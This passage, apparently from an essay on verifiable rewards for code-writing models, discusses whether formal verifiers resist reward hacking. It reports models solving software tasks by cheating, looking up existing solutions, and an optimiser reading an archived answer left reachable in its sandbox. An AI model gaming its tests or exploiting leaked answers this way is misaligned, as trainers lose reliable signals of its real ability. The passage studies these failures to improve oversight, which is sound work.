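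Its evidence comes from tests, language-model judges and user feedback rather than formal proofs. In one experiment, a model had to fix problems in real software projects. The researchers filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored how the model worked. The share of tasks it solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

The objection is partly right for proofs, because a stronger model can find more ways to meet a weak specification and may find bugs that make the verifier unsound. But it can't make a sound verifier accept a program that violates its specification. Rice's theorem, which the Qwen Team cites in support of its claim, doesn't rule out such a verifier.

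A proof also doesn't show how the model got its answer. In the Qwen Team's data, the model looked up existing solutions in 4.32% of its attempts, and 72.34% of those attempts passed, compared with 59.99% overall. In one of Jain and colleagues' experiments, an optimiser also read an archived answer that its sandbox had left accessible.

A reward can also stop being useful even if no model games it. Once a model solves nearly every task, pass-or-fail results provide almost no information for training, and trainers need harder tasks. Rewarding speed while requiring a proof that the new program is equivalent to the original delays this problem, because a correct program can usually be made a little faster until it approaches the hardware's limits.

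Developers can therefore keep the same verifier for a long time, apart from fixing bugs, while they change the tasks, specifications and monitoring around it. When they strengthen a specification, they need to recheck the archive, as they do after fixing a bug in the verifier.
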